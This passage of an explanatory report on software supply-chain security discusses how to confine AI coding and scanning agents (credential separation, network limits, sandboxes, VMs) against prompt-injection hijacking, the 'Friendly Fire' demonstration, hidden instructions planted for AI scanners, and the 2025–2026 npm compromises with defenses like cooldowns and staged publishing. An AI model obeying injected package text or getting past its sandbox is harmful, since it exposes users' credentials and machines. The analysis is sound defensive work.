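The companies also document several ways to limit what a hijacked agent can do, and these are a better answer to AI Now than the classifiers are.

An agent doesn't need to hold credentials. Anthropic describes a setup in which a separate program adds the credential to each request, so the agent can use a service without seeing the credential. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the cloud version of Codex deletes its secrets before the agent starts and then runs offline by default. Codex also has a read-only mode.

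Both file and network access need to be restricted. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that an agent with network access could send out any sensitive file it can read, while one with unrestricted file access could escape its sandbox and reach the network. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but Claude Code's file tools and add-ons still run directly on the user's machine. Anthropic therefore considers the sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended work, and says a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, gives the strongest separation. Anthropic also says the auto mode classifier is "not an isolation boundary".

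*The Friendly Fire Exploit* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog, argues that Codex's default settings, which keep the network off and allow changes only inside the project folder, would block the attack. According to OpenAI, auto-review mode keeps the same sandbox and reviews only requests to go beyond it. In an internal sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the reviewer never saw them, so the sandbox boundary matters more than the reviewer for most actions. AI Now's brief doesn't explain how the commands got past the sandbox in Codex, so the demonstration doesn't settle whether Vaughan is right.

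AI Now replies that sandboxes fail too, and cites two vulnerabilities disclosed in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. Friendly Fire didn't include an escape, but an attacker who can run commands inside a sandbox can look for one. This is a good reason not to keep anything valuable on the same machine, but a weaker reason to avoid sandboxes, because the attacker needs a second flaw to get out and may then reach only a temporary machine with no credentials.

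Anything that leaves the sandbox can also carry an attack. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that probe systems for weaknesses, recommends separating the worker, which handles hostile material, from the orchestrator, which directs the worker. The two should run in different containers on different networks, with no shared folders, and the orchestrator should treat every file from the worker as untrusted. A malware scanner can go further by returning only a verdict and line numbers in a fixed format.

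### What each restriction costs

Agents are better than a single model call because they can investigate, and some of these restrictions limit investigation.

| Restriction | What it protects | What the scanner loses |
|---|---|---|
| No credentials | Accounts and other systems | Very little for public packages |
| No network | Data the agent can read | Author history, download counts, reports on web addresses, code the package would fetch |
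| No running of code | The machine doing the scan | The behavior of disguised code, proof that a bug is real |
| Output in a fixed format | Programs and agents that use the result | Detailed explanations and suggested patches |

Cutting off a scanner's network access could make it less effective, since it needs download statistics to recognize imitated package names reliably. An ordinary program can collect those statistics and the package author's history beforehand and pass them to the model as text. This covers predictable lookups but not those the agent decides to make during the scan, such as checking an address it has just decoded. A list of permitted sites would allow some of those lookups, but could also give data a way out.

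A scanner that can't run code can still read a recording of what a package does when a separate sandbox runs it. The package then runs where the defender expects it to, with nothing there to steal. However, the recording is untrusted text, just like the package's code.

Running code helps rule out false alarms about vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Codex Security*, a scanner for a team's own repositories, tests likely vulnerabilities in an isolated environment before reporting them. OpenAI reports that the scanner's false-positive rate fell by more than half during the beta, but doesn't separate the effect of this testing from other improvements. If scanners never ran code, maintainers like curl's would receive more unproven reports.

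### How far the finding reaches

Friendly Fire applies most directly to a general coding agent that checks a stranger's code on a developer's own machine. The agent can run commands there, and the machine usually holds passwords and keys. For this use, AI Now's advice is sound even if attacks are rare, because using a temporary virtual machine without credentials is a small inconvenience compared with a successful attack.

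The risk also applies to agents that review proposed changes inside automated build systems. Microsoft (2026) notes that the machines running these reviews may receive cloud credentials and tokens for publishing packages. A successful attack there could spread to everyone who installs the project's software. Anthropic's documentation for *Claude Code Security Review*, a tool that does such reviews, states that the tool isn't hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted changes. That restriction rules it out as a malware scanner for code from strangers.

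The demonstration doesn't show that a confined scanner is dangerous to its user. The tools Datadog describes for BewAIre's agent, for example, read files and look up information. An agent with only tools like these can still be misled, but it can't run the attacker's commands.

AI Now's recommendation covers even confined scanners, because the group also advises against agents that read untrusted data if their output informs security decisions, as every malware scanner's output does. The objection has some merit where a clean verdict from the agent can overrule another check, since text in the package may have misled the agent. It has much less where the agent can only add alarms. If a company still blocks whatever its other tools flag, a misled agent lets through nothing the company would otherwise have stopped.

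## The North Korean npm compromises: malicious behaviour outside the scanned file

Even an agent that no attacker can mislead will pass malware if the harmful part isn't in the files it reads. In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* linked four attacks on npm packages to one group. It also described several ways attackers now keep harmful behavior out of the package a scanner examines. npm and GitHub introduced several defenses in 2026 that don't depend on the scanner reaching a correct verdict.

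### Four compromises in about a year

The attackers compromised typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk in September 2025, and axios in March 2026. Researchers had already linked the axios attack to a North Korean group that steals money and is known by names such as Sapphire Sleet. Amazon attributed all four attacks to this group with "medium confidence", citing reused code, similar methods and the servers that the malware contacted. Amazon lists install scripts among these methods, but the code in debug and chalk ran in web browsers instead.

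The malicious file in typo-crypto did nothing until a program gave it a particular input, and few people downloaded it. Amazon thinks the attack was a trial run. Amazon found the file only while investigating the axios attack, so the file had apparently gone unreported for more than a year.

The attack on debug and chalk was much larger. Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* reports that the attackers posed as npm support and told a maintainer to update the account's two-factor credentials. The maintainer followed the instructions, which gave the attackers access to the account. They then published malicious versions of 18 packages, which redirected cryptocurrency payments in the browsers of people who visited affected websites.

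The versions were available for about two hours. Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reports that 99% of cloud environments in its data already used at least one of the packages, and that the malicious code reached at least 10% of environments in those two hours. The attackers reportedly stole very little, and Wiz considered the main harm to be the hours companies spent making sure they were safe.

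Aikido's *We got lucky* puts the packages' combined downloads at 2.6 billion a week and cites JFrog's estimate that people downloaded the malicious versions 2.6 million times. At the normal rate, the packages would get about 31 million downloads in two hours, so only about one in 12 would have delivered malware. Many projects install exact versions that they recorded earlier, which probably protected them.

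The axios attackers spent about two weeks deceiving the package's lead maintainer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the maintainer's account. The attackers posed as a company's founder, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that some software was out of date and installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers control of the maintainer's computer.

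The first malicious version of axios, which has more than 100 million downloads a week, appeared at 00:21 UTC on March 31. People outside the project noticed it around 01:00 and posted warnings, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete them. npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15, almost three hours after the first appeared.

### Why an author's reputation didn't help

Datadog's agent looks up an author's history because a long, consistent record is evidence that a change is safe. In these attacks, the record belonged to the victim, so it did not show that the attacker's changes were safe.

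In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, including the attacks on debug, chalk and axios. A check for unfamiliar publishers would have passed all 21 npm releases whose publisher Santos-Grueiro could identify or infer, because the attackers used accounts that had published the packages before.

Comparing how releases were made works somewhat better. An optional setting in pnpm, another program for installing npm packages, blocks a release that has weaker proof of its origin than an earlier one. It would have blocked both malicious versions of axios, because earlier versions had come through trusted publishing. But it would have allowed the malicious releases of debug and chalk, whose earlier versions had no such proof. It would have blocked 17 of the 41 malicious releases, though Santos-Grueiro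 estimates that attackers with the same access could have supplied enough proof to get 15 of those 17 accepted.

The setting also causes false alarms. It stopped the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages from installing. Fourteen of them were blocked because a maintainer had manually released one genuine security fix for another package, semver.

An attacker can also earn trust instead of stealing it. Defense One's *Amazon uncovers broad North Korean hacking campaign against open-source software* recalls the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a data-compression tool, in which an account spent years gaining other developers' trust before trying to insert a backdoor. Amazon reports that some attackers now publish useful packages and maintain them for weeks or months. A scanner that checked such an author's history would find real work and no sign of what the author planned to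 do next.

### What a scanner would need to see

Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* compared the first malicious version of axios with the one before it and found that all 85 of the library's source files were identical. The attackers had changed only the file that describes the package, adding one line that made axios depend on a package called plain-crypto-js. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) explains that this second package, whose name imitated the popular crypto-js, installed a program that gave the attackers remote control of the computer.

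A scanner could therefore have read every line of the axios library and correctly found nothing harmful. Checking an infected computer later could also mislead, because the malware left behind a clean description of plain-crypto-js, according to UNU's *When trust becomes a weapon*.

Amazon describes other ways it has seen attackers hide harmful behavior, and it doesn't attribute all of them to the North Korean group.

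| What Amazon observed | What the scanned package contains | What a scanner would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior divided among several packages | One part that looks ordinary | The other packages, including any published later, and how they work together |
| Harmful content supplied from elsewhere | Code that fetches files or settings | Whatever the outside source will send, now and in the future |
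| Strong encryption | Unreadable data and code to decrypt it | The key, which is not in the package |
| Code that stays quiet under inspection | Code that checks its surroundings before acting | A recording from a machine that the attacker would want to infect |

An agent can obtain some of this information, for example by opening a package's dependencies or comparing a release with the previous one. Even an ordinary program could have detected that the only change to axios was a new dependency that had appeared on npm 18 hours earlier. Legitimate updates also add new dependencies, so someone would have to measure how many false alarms a rule that flags such changes would cause.

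Other information doesn't exist yet when the scan runs. Suppose a package downloads its settings from a website every time it starts. On Monday the website sends ordinary settings, and on Friday the site's owner replaces them with instructions to steal passwords. The package is the same on both days, so a scanner that reads only the package has to give the same verdict on both and will be wrong on one of them. A better model may explain the risk more clearly, but it can't tell from the code what the website will send on Friday.

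If 1,000 packages worked this way and five had malicious owners, flagging them all would catch the five but raise 995 false alarms, a precision of 0.5%. Passing them all would miss the five. To do better, the scanner would need evidence about the owners or the websites, because the code would not distinguish the five from the rest.

A sandbox has a similar problem. It records what a package does during one run, but if the malware acts only on a real developer's machine, a clean recording may mean that the malware detected the sandbox. Amazon also reports that some attackers' servers send harmless content unless a request appears to come from the malware itself.

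Amazon gives no figures for how common these practices are. Most of the malware in the collection by Guo and colleagues used no evasion technique, so scanning individual packages still catches a lot. It could also have caught the axios compromise if the scanner had examined plain-crypto-js, an npm package that itself contained harmful code. But any scanner that judges one file or package by itself can miss malicious behaviour outside it, however good its model is.

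### What generative AI changes

Amazon argues that many malicious packages used to be easy to recognize because they had poor documentation, broken language or code copied from earlier malware. It says generative AI removes many of these signs, because attackers can now produce fluent documentation, a plausible project history and a different version of the code for every attack.

This is plausible, and the signs used to work. The malware that Guo and colleagues collected included many copies of the same code, so recognizing a copy was an effective way to catch the next attack. But Amazon presents no samples, counts or comparison of older and newer malware to show how far AI has changed this. Amazon reports having seen the practices in the table, but it describes the use of AI only as something attackers can do.

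Some of the signs were fading for other reasons. Guo and colleagues found that malware from 2023 was already simpler and looked more like ordinary software than malware from 2021. Malware still reuses code, however. The worm that got past npm's scan in September 2026 used code that researchers had already documented.

The debug, chalk and axios packages were real, with documentation and years of history, so the attackers also didn't need AI to make them look convincing and only had to take over an account.

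Poor documentation may now be less useful as a warning sign, depending on how common it is among malicious and harmless packages. Suppose 60% of malicious packages and 20% of harmless ones have poor documentation. Finding it would then triple the odds that a package is malicious. If AI reduced the figure for malicious packages to 20%, poor documentation would no longer be evidence. Signs based on behavior should stay useful longer, because malware that steals passwords still has to read them and send them somewhere, although the code that does this may be in another package.

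Attackers were already putting hidden instructions for AI scanners in malicious packages, and Amazon's clearest prediction is that this will become more common.

### Install scripts off by default

npm 12, released in July 2026, no longer runs the install scripts of a project's dependencies automatically. GitHub (2026) explains that developers can list the packages that have such scripts, approve the ones they trust and save the approvals with the project. This doesn't require anybody to detect malware first, because a malicious script is blocked along with all the harmless ones that nobody has approved.

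The change should stop a lot of existing malware with little disruption to most packages, because install scripts are common in npm malware and rare elsewhere. Of the four compromised packages, though, it would clearly have helped only with axios. The malicious code in debug and chalk ran when somebody opened a website, and the code in typo-crypto ran when a program used the package. The node-ipc malware that Datadog caught in May also ran when the package was used.

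Attackers can therefore adapt, and the protection covers only people who upgrade. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware welcomed the new default but worried that developers would adopt it slowly. McCarty also warned that it could come close to "security theatre" if it caused too much friction. Developers who have to approve many scripts may stop examining them, as users of coding agents do with permission prompts.

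### Waiting before adopting a new version

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes a tool ignore a new version until it has been public for a set time. If someone discovers that the version is malicious and the registry removes it during that time, users with a cooldown never install it.

Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's dependencies, has by default waited three days after a new version is released before proposing it. Waiting periods were uncommon before that. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted one by the end of April, and most of those chose seven days. One other project had misspelled the setting, so its updates weren't delayed.

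Dependabot's default doesn't affect packages that a developer or coding agent installs directly. npm and pip, the standard installer for Python packages, offer a waiting period that users have to turn on. Since version 11, pnpm has applied a one-day wait by default, but it still installs a version less than a day old if no older one meets the project's requirements.

The best evidence for waiting comes from Santos-Grueiro. The 41 reconstructed malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The study also measured how soon a public warning appeared for 4,229 malicious versions of existing npm packages.

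| Waiting period | Reconstructed releases kept out, of 41 | Malicious versions with a public warning by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 | 90% |

Six of the 41 releases were from 2026: two of axios and four of the Python packages litellm and telnyx. A one-day wait would have kept out all six. AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* adds three more attacks from 2026, on Bitwarden CLI, TanStack and node-ipc. All three ended in less than a day, and the TanStack attack lasted 30 minutes, so a one-day wait would have protected users from them too.

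Both sets consist of well-known attacks, which people probably noticed sooner than average. The result is less favorable in the larger set, where nearly a quarter of the malicious versions had no public warning after a day. That figure may be too pessimistic, because warnings often appear after a registry has removed the version. But neither set includes undiscovered malware, and no practical waiting period would have been long enough to avoid the malicious file in typo-crypto.

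Recommendations differ on how long to delay updates. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. Tassio (2026), who compared malware detection times with npm downloads, recommends eight days. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* defends three days as long enough to avoid most of these attacks without delaying updates longer than necessary.

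The benefit of waiting longer falls quickly. If people found malicious releases at a constant rate, with half of them gone after 3.1 hours, fewer than 1% would last a full day. In Santos-Grueiro's set, at least four of the 41 did. Most attacks are easy to notice once somebody looks, and extra days help only with the few that are much harder.

### How a delay helps slower scanners

If users wait, a scanner doesn't have to be fast. In the node-ipc attack, anyone who waited a day would have been safe even if the scanners had taken several hours instead of a few minutes.

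npm's scan before release typically takes about five minutes. A one-day wait is nearly 300 times as long, so an agent can investigate the dependencies, a sandbox can observe the package for longer, and a person can review uncertain results. Researchers can also compare a release with others that appeared later the same day, which could reveal an attack divided among several packages.

The delay also makes false alarms less disruptive. In the earlier example of npm with a 1% false-positive rate, 300 harmless releases a day would have to wait for a verdict. If users are already waiting three days, reviewers can clear most of those releases in that time without holding anyone up, so a registry could use a scanner that flags more releases.

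Scanners can examine a release without installing it on a real developer's machine, so they can detect attacks even if everybody waits to install it. But a universal delay might only postpone the discovery of malware that scanners can't recognize and that people notice only after it has caused harm.

### When waiting doesn't work

Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes, leaving users exposed to the flaws they repair. Dependabot therefore proposes security updates immediately. AWS also recommends overriding the wait for packages with known vulnerabilities, but its example script for npm installs the newest version of each affected package, which is not necessarily the version with the fix. If an attacker had published a malicious version that day, the script could install it.

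These exceptions also depend on somebody having announced the vulnerability. A release that quietly fixes a serious flaw has to wait like any other.

GitHub acknowledges that a delay does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. Build systems may be a less serious exception than GitHub suggests, because AWS notes that several attacks it lists had valid origin records and still ended within a day. Content supplied from elsewhere is a harder problem, because an attacker can change it after everyone's waiting period has ended and make the package malicious without a new release.

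### Human approval and package firewalls

Staged publishing, described in GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), holds a new version in a queue, and no one can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. An attacker who steals a publishing token from an automated build system can put malware in the queue but can't release it. Since September, maintainers have also had to wait for npm's malware scan to finish before approving a version.

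Approval should help most when the attacker has only a token. Of the 41 malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's study, attackers published 20 with a stolen token and 21 from an account they had taken over. The debug, chalk and axios attacks were among those 21. Approval might not have stopped them, because an attacker who controls a maintainer's account may also be able to complete the second check or trick the maintainer into doing it.

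Staged publishing is optional for now. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes GitHub's automatic changes as moderate and notes that the strongest protections remain optional and unevenly adopted. From around January 2027, tokens that skip two-factor authentication will only be able to add versions to the staging queue, not publish them directly, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

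The package firewall that GitHub introduced in October 2026 lets a company apply several of these rules in one place. GitHub (2026) describes it as a checkpoint between the registry and the machines that request packages, including build systems and coding agents. Administrators can set a waiting period, block packages listed in GitHub's database of malware and vulnerabilities, and check whether a release has weaker proof of origin than the package's earlier releases. If this check works like pnpm's, it will also block some legitimate releases.

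The firewall could be especially useful for coding agents because it applies the company's rules even when an agent doesn't check where software came from before installing it. In Shan's tests, agents almost never checked. The service is still in preview for corporate customers, and it works only on machines configured to use it. An agent on any other machine can still install a version published a minute ago.
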